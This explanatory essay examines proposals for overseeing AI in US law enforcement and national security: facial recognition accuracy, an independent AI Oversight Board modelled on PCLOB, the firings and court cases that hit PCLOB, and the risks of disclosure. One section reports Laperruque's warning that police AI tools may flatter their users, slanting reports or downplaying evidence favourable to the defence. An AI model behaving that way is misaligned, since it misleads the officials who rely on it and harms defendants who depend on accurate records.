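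Givens proposed a sixth measure, a ban on untargeted scans that identify everyone who passes a camera. She cited false positive rates of 81 to 96 percent in pilot programs, taking the higher figure from the same Independent report that Laperruque used. Those figures come from British trials and are the share of alerts that were false, not the share of all faces scanned. When almost nobody in a crowd is on a watchlist, most alerts can be false even if the software rarely errs on any one face. Givens would keep the ban even if the error rates fell, because she considers such scanning unacceptable dragnet surveillance. Laperruque left the ban off his list of five, although a strict warrant rule would leave little room for scanning crowds.

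### The replies of vendors and police

Defenders of facial recognition correctly reply that its accuracy has improved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports dramatic gains in NIST's evaluations, with errors now about one time in 1,000, depending on conditions. In 2024, Laperruque acknowledged claims that some systems had overcome demographic differences in accuracy.

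Facial recognition is most accurate in controlled settings with cooperative people, such as unlocking a phone or verifying a passport. The Federation of American Scientists says accuracy is much lower and harder to measure when the software identifies people from surveillance images. Biometric Update's *Congressional hearing reveals deep concerns about federal surveillance practices* reports that Rochelle Garza, chair of the US Commission on Civil Rights, has warned of significant risks to marginalized groups, and that the commission cited troubling differences in accuracy by race and gender.

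At Laperruque's hearing, the chairman asked Ajay Amlani, an executive at the biometrics company iProov, how reliable facial recognition was. Amlani replied that people had become very comfortable using their faces to secure their devices. Unlocking a device this way is verification, which compares a face with one claimed identity, and Amlani had earlier stressed that it is very different from recognition. A police search compares a face with a whole database, so success in unlocking phones does not show how well such searches work.

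Police also reply that a match is only a lead. Laperruque quoted Amazon using this reasoning to defend a system that always returned five candidates. Amazon said police were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". A weak lead can be useful if detectives treat it as weak, but vendors have sometimes encouraged them to treat it as strong. Laperruque cited Clearview AI's claim that customers would "almost never get a false positive". Ten federal law enforcement bodies had used Clearview by 2021.

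If police already treat matches as leads, the limit on reliance would add little burden, because it would only make their stated practice binding. The rule could still fail if the extra evidence is not independent of the match. For example, a detective might show the matched photo to a witness, who picks it because of the same resemblance that produced the match. This is a reason to pair the rule with the training Laperruque asks for.

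Better accuracy would not prevent deliberate misuse. Givens described how police in Baltimore scanned people protesting the death of Freddie Gray and arrested those with outstanding warrants for unrelated offenses. More accurate software would have helped the police find more of them. Some Republicans also worry about misuse. Biometric Update reports that Representatives Andy Biggs and Warren Davidson wrote to the federal firearms bureau with serious concerns about its use of facial recognition to identify gun owners. The warrant rule and the serious-crime limit address such cases directly.

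### AI that flatters its user

Unlike facial recognition, which gives police a list of faces, newer AI tools write reports and summaries on which a case may depend. In *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, Laperruque (2026) warns that these tools may produce what police and prosecutors want to hear. Tech Policy Press, where he is a fellow, published the article on August 5 as the first in a three-part series on AI in policing.

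Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) describes sycophancy as a pattern in which an AI model "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". Laperruque explains it as a feedback loop. People tend to rate agreeable answers higher and use agreeable systems more. Developers train models partly on those reactions, so the models become more agreeable, and people rely on them more.

He applies this to three kinds of product. Axon sells software that drafts police reports from body camera footage, and officers may prefer drafts that make them seem calm and professional. Over time, the software might describe stops and uses of force as justified by default. Truleo sells a tool that summarizes case files and suggests leads, and investigators may favor summaries that confirm their existing suspicions. Thomson Reuters offers prosecutors an assistant that reviews evidence. If it learned to please them,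 it might be too slow to label evidence as Brady material, which is evidence favorable to the defense that prosecutors must disclose.

By this argument, relying on human review has a weakness. A detective can reject a bad facial match because the face looks wrong or the suspect has an alibi, but will find it harder to notice a slanted summary that agrees with what they already believe. The officer who checks an automated report may also be the person who looks good in it, so someone with no stake in the case would have to do the checking. Laperruque adds that other people may think the slanted text came from an unbiased source.

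Laperruque cites no documented case of sycophancy distorting a police report or a prosecution. He presents the danger as easy to imagine and describes much of it through questions. AI's general tendency toward sycophancy is well documented, so the risk is credible, but its size in police work is unknown.

At a minimum, Laperruque wants independent testing for sycophancy, bias and accuracy. He says this would be difficult for Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports, because no independent body reviews it and it does not track which parts of a report the officer edited. An auditor therefore can't tell how often the AI made mistakes or what kind they were. He suggests that it may be best to pause buying and using such tools, especially those that have not been tried in lower-stakes settings.

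## Transparency and independent oversight of AI used in secret

Outsiders can argue about facial recognition because researchers have tested the software and reporters have traced wrongful arrests to it. But Laperruque told the committee that the public has no broad list of the other AI products used in national security. Without one, nobody outside government can judge whether a tool helps catch terrorists, wastes investigators' time or harms innocent people.

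The chairman later asked him which AI risks were real and which were only perceived. In written answers that the House Committee on Homeland Security printed with the hearing record, Laperruque replied that the public cannot tell which systems are causing harm now and which dangers are theoretical. Secrecy prevents officials from showing the public that these systems work, and it also prevents Laperruque from showing that they have done damage. His examples of failure are hypothetical or come from ordinary policing, so his case for oversight rests on the public's inability to check secret AI rather than on a documented record of abuse.

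Laperruque accepts that some secrecy is legitimate to protect active investigations and intelligence sources and methods. But he says overclassification adds to the secrecy, and that secrecy "cannot be an excuse for inaction." He asked Congress for four measures in addition to statutory limits on particular technologies.

### What he asked Congress to do

Laperruque's main oversight proposal is an AI Oversight Board, a bipartisan and independent body within the executive branch. Its members and staff would have security clearances and access to every use of AI in national security. They would encourage better practices and check that agencies follow the rules. They would also publish reports, seek the declassification of documents, consult outside experts and affected communities, and recommend policies to the administration and Congress. Laperruque did not propose letting the board block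 a tool. If it found that terrorist-screening software flagged the wrong people, it could tell the agency, the president and Congress, but one of them would have to end the software's use.

Second, Congress would require the government to review key documents and decide what it could declassify. The review would cover impact assessments, agency rules for using AI, legal analyses and studies of whether the systems work. If heavy redactions made a document hard to understand, the government would have to publish an unclassified summary with it. Congress created a similar duty in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 for significant opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance cases in secret.

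The comparison is limited because judges write opinions when they have cases to decide, while an agency might not write an impact assessment unless a rule requires it. The Framework's requirement for national security systems ended in June 2026. Unless the unpublished replacement policy restores it, there would be fewer documents to review under a declassification law than in 2024. Congress would also have to require agencies to write the assessments.

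Third, agencies would report every year on the AI they use. Laperruque's model is the annual surveillance report published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That report consists largely of figures that Congress required in 2015.

Finally, Congress would require agencies to adopt mechanisms like these when it funds new uses of AI in national security. Laperruque does not want agencies to deploy AI now and work out good practice later. Unlike an annual report, a funding condition can bind an agency before it deploys a tool. He did not say what should happen to an agency that took the money and neglected the conditions, so lawmakers would have to write the penalty.

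### The phones copied at the border

Disclosure can be incomplete even for AI used outside classified settings. Laperruque called the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 public inventory of such AI a positive step but found "disturbing gaps and omissions" in it. The inventory listed ICE's use of facial recognition only in Homeland Security Investigations, the agency's criminal investigations arm, although public reporting had confirmed its use in general immigration enforcement. It also included the Customs and Border Protection (CBP) program that checks travelers entering and leaving the country, but not Border Patrol agents' use of the technology in the field.

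His most detailed example was a tool that was on the list, ICE's "Mobile Device Analytics", which searches cell phone data for evidence, relationships and criminal networks and recognizes objects such as firearms, drugs and money. Separately, CBP copies data from phones during border searches. According to a 2022 article in The Register that Laperruque cited, CBP downloaded text messages, photos, call logs and other data from up to 10,000 phones a year into a central database, kept the data for 15 years, and gave 2,700 staff access to it.

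At that rate, the database could eventually hold the contents of 150,000 phones, along with messages from everyone who had written to their owners. Officers could never read all of it, but software could search it for objects or trace contacts from one phone to another, including between people nobody suspected of a crime. Laperruque warned that combining the tool with the database "could supercharge warrantless surveillance."

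He asked whether the department had combined them, without claiming that it had. He also asked, if it had, how often staff ran the tool on the database, how many staff did so and for what purposes. The inventory did not include this information, but his proposed annual report would include some of it.

| Required item | What it would reveal about the phone tool | What could remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
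| Types of AI technology used | That ICE has software for recognizing objects and mapping relationships, which the inventory already disclosed | Whether the software is accurate |
| Types of data each technology analyzes | Whether ICE runs it on phones copied at the border | The source of the data, if ICE wrote only "cell phone data" |
| Types of government activity it supports | Whether staff use it for smuggling cases, immigration enforcement or something else | How much they use it for each |
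| Number of people affected, and how | How many people it led agents to question, search or investigate | People whose messages were on someone else's phone, unless ICE counted them |
| Number of court proceedings with evidence from AI | How often its results reached criminal, immigration or administrative proceedings | Its role in investigations that never led to a proceeding |

The second item matters most here, and it would work only if Congress required agencies to name the source of the data. The fifth is broader than it looks because it covers evidence "derived from" AI. Suppose the software links a traveler to a smuggler, and agents use the link to get a warrant and find drugs in the traveler's house. Prosecutors could present the drugs in court without mentioning the software, but ICE would still have to count the case.

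None of the five items would show how many employees use the tool or how often, two questions that Laperruque asked. He wanted the inventory to provide more of that information. If Congress adopted the annual report without improving the inventory, both questions would remain unanswered.

The surveillance report that he took as a model gives yearly counts of the FBI's searches for Americans' information in data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That law lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, which also sweeps up Americans' messages. The FBI made more than 57,000 such searches in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Yearly figures like these can show a large change in the FBI's behavior without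 naming anyone it searched for, but they don't show whether the change was good.

### PCLOB's record before 2025

Laperruque based his board on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), whose members can examine classified counterterrorism programs. His best evidence for the model is PCLOB's 2014 report on the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. PCLOB found that the program had provided no meaningful counterterrorism value, despite its supporters' claims, and Congress outlawed it the following year.

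Laperruque called the report "invaluable to the public debate", but its separate effect on Congress is hard to measure. Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, had already exposed the program in 2013, and lawmakers were under pressure to act. PCLOB checked the government's claims of success against classified records, which no outside critic could do. An AI board could do the same for a tool whose users say it stops attacks. However, the public already knew about the program PCLOB was examining. An AI board would often have to start with tools that nobody outside government had heard of, and the 2014 report provides little evidence of how well it would do that.

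PCLOB also published reports on Section 702 in 2014 and 2023. Laperruque credits this work with declassifying hundreds of facts and producing more than a dozen policy recommendations. According to Nextgov, PCLOB played a major role in exposing violations. The FBI has acknowledged improper searches for people involved in the January 6 Capitol riot and people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests.

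In 2024, Congress renewed Section 702 for two years with reforms focused largely on the FBI's compliance. Congress left out the warrant requirement that privacy advocates had long sought for searches of Americans' data. PCLOB could inform that decision but had no power over it, and the same would be true of the AI board.

### The firings and the courts

On January 21, 2025, eight months after Laperruque's testimony, a White House personnel official emailed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) and told them to resign within two days or be fired. The White House did not ask the Republican member, Beth Williams, to leave, according to The Record. The fifth seat was already vacant, so the firings left PCLOB without the three members it needs to start new inquiries or finalize recommendations.

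Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Trump had nominated both in his first term. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, they alleged that the firings were meant only to deny PCLOB a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy and civil liberties. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them on May 21, 2025, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported. He held that Congress, by creating an independent body, had implied that the president could not remove its members without cause.

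Six weeks later, an appeals court suspended his order. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) found that the government would probably win, because PCLOB's statute "contains no language restricting the President's removal power." Courts have occasionally inferred such a restriction, but only for bodies that decide cases, and PCLOB only analyzes and advises. The court later paused the appeal until the Supreme Court ruled on the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

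In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the law that let a president fire FTC commissioners only for cause. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The Court held that these are executive powers and that the president must be able to remove the people who exercise them.

As of early December, the appeals court does not appear to have ruled in PCLOB's case. On November 13, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the fired members. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel had considered the removal of members of "two obscure government boards". One of them was very probably PCLOB.

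### What a new board would need

The litigation raises separate questions about whether Congress has protected an AI Oversight Board's members from removal and whether the Constitution allows it to do so.

When Congress writes the law, it can settle whether the president may fire the new board's members at will. Laperruque urged lawmakers to model the board on PCLOB "in its structure". PCLOB's statute does not address removal, so if lawmakers copied it unchanged, the president could fire the new members at will on the appeals court's reasoning. Laperruque also recommended asking PCLOB and others which features to change, so adding an explicit protection against removal would fit his proposal.

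The constitutional question is harder. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left open the status of offices that exercise no executive power. It cited a passage in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that treats investigating and informing as work Congress could give to its own committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes the Court's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. Laperruque's board would study agencies and write reports without acting against private parties, so it has a better claim to protection from removal than the FTC had.

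The claim could still fail because Laperruque wants the board inside the executive branch. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that PCLOB's members are principal officers because they report only to the president. The president can generally remove such officers at will. Congress could avoid the problem by putting the board in the legislative branch, but agencies might then resist giving it access to all their classified systems.

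The Congressional Research Service lists other ways for Congress to limit a president's influence over commissions. Congress can require a minimum number of members before a commission acts, or a supermajority vote so that at least one member of the minority party has to agree. These tools suit a regulator, because a president who wants new regulations has to keep enough members in place. They work badly for a watchdog, because under a quorum rule a president who wants less oversight can stop its work by firing a few members.

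PCLOB's party-balance rule did not prevent this either, because it limits each party to three of the five seats but does not require a president to fill the others. LeBlanc asked what would stop Trump from removing Democratic members again if the Senate confirmed new ones, according to Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025).

### A board with one member

PCLOB stayed open after the firings. In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, its members had adopted a policy for operating without one. Williams has explained that the policy lets staff continue substantive projects and publish the resulting reports as long as one member remains. So staff could finish work the full board had approved.

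In April 2026, they published a report on Section 702, shortly before the law was due to expire. They concluded that the program remained highly valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance. They also warned that the FBI might miss threats if it did not search for Americans' information when appropriate. Williams had separately published an op-ed urging Congress to renew the law.

"This is not a real PCLOB report, it's a BethCLOB report," Laperruque told Nextgov. He objected that PCLOB was supposed to be independent and multi-member, and was now neither. A PCLOB spokesperson replied that the staff had worked under rules adopted when the board had a quorum.

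The reply addresses whether PCLOB could publish the report but not Laperruque's complaint about who endorsed it. On a full board, members from the other party could have challenged the findings or published a dissent. Their absence does not make the findings wrong, and the remaining staff have criticized the government on other subjects. A staff report described in PCLOB's *Events and Press* found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity" and has little effect on where resources go.

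This makes an AI board hard to design. A president can stop the board's work by firing members if it needs a quorum, but if one member can continue alone, the board may publish reports without the disagreement among members that makes them credible. Congress could reduce the problem by letting members stay until the Senate confirms their successors and by requiring staff to investigate certain subjects every year. A long period without a quorum would be especially damaging for AI oversight, because staff limited to old projects could not examine tools that agencies bought after the firings.

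Laperruque offered a partial answer in 2024, when he said the board should not be solely responsible for transparency. Agencies themselves would produce annual reports and conduct declassification reviews. An advantage of this is that agencies can report even when the board is depleted, as intelligence officials did in 2026, when they published the surveillance figures on the same day as the Section 702 staff report although PCLOB had only one member. But agencies compile their own figures, and without a working board, Congress would have to find the staff and time to check them.

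### Whether disclosure would help adversaries

The main objection to these proposals is that disclosure can help adversaries avoid detection. A smuggler who learns that software searches phones for pictures of drugs can stop taking such pictures or cross the border with an empty phone. Facts that are harmless on their own may also reveal a capability when combined.

Disclosure is riskiest for studies of whether AI works, which Laperruque wants the government to review for release. For example, a study might show that a border surveillance system misses people in fog. Taxpayers would want to know that before Congress bought more of the systems, but smugglers could use the same finding to avoid detection.

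Declassification review partly answers the objection because it does not require the government to release everything. Officials could withhold a tool's technical settings and the conditions under which it fails, but publish its purpose, the rules for its use and a general account of its performance. Even a summary of some findings would reveal too much. In those cases, Laperruque would have the oversight board make private recommendations directly to the agency. He also wants Congress to receive full descriptions of secret uses.

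The objection is weak in the phone example. The department had already told the public which objects the ICE tool recognizes, and a careful smuggler would assume that border agents might copy a phone. That smuggler would learn little from finding out whether ICE runs the tool on the border database, but ordinary travelers would learn whether software may search their messages for the next 15 years.

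Laperruque also argues that openness makes AI better, because more experts can find its faults. This argument is most convincing for widely used technology such as facial recognition, and less so for a specialized intelligence tool if publishing enough detail for a useful test would also show a target how to evade it.

Even when disclosure is safe, officials could withhold documents that might embarrass the government they work for, because they would have to review the documents but not publish them. The required summaries would help, but officials would write those too. Laperruque's board would push for more disclosure, as PCLOB did on Section 702. But if a president had removed most of the board's members, an agency could refuse its requests with little consequence unless Congress pressed the matter itself.
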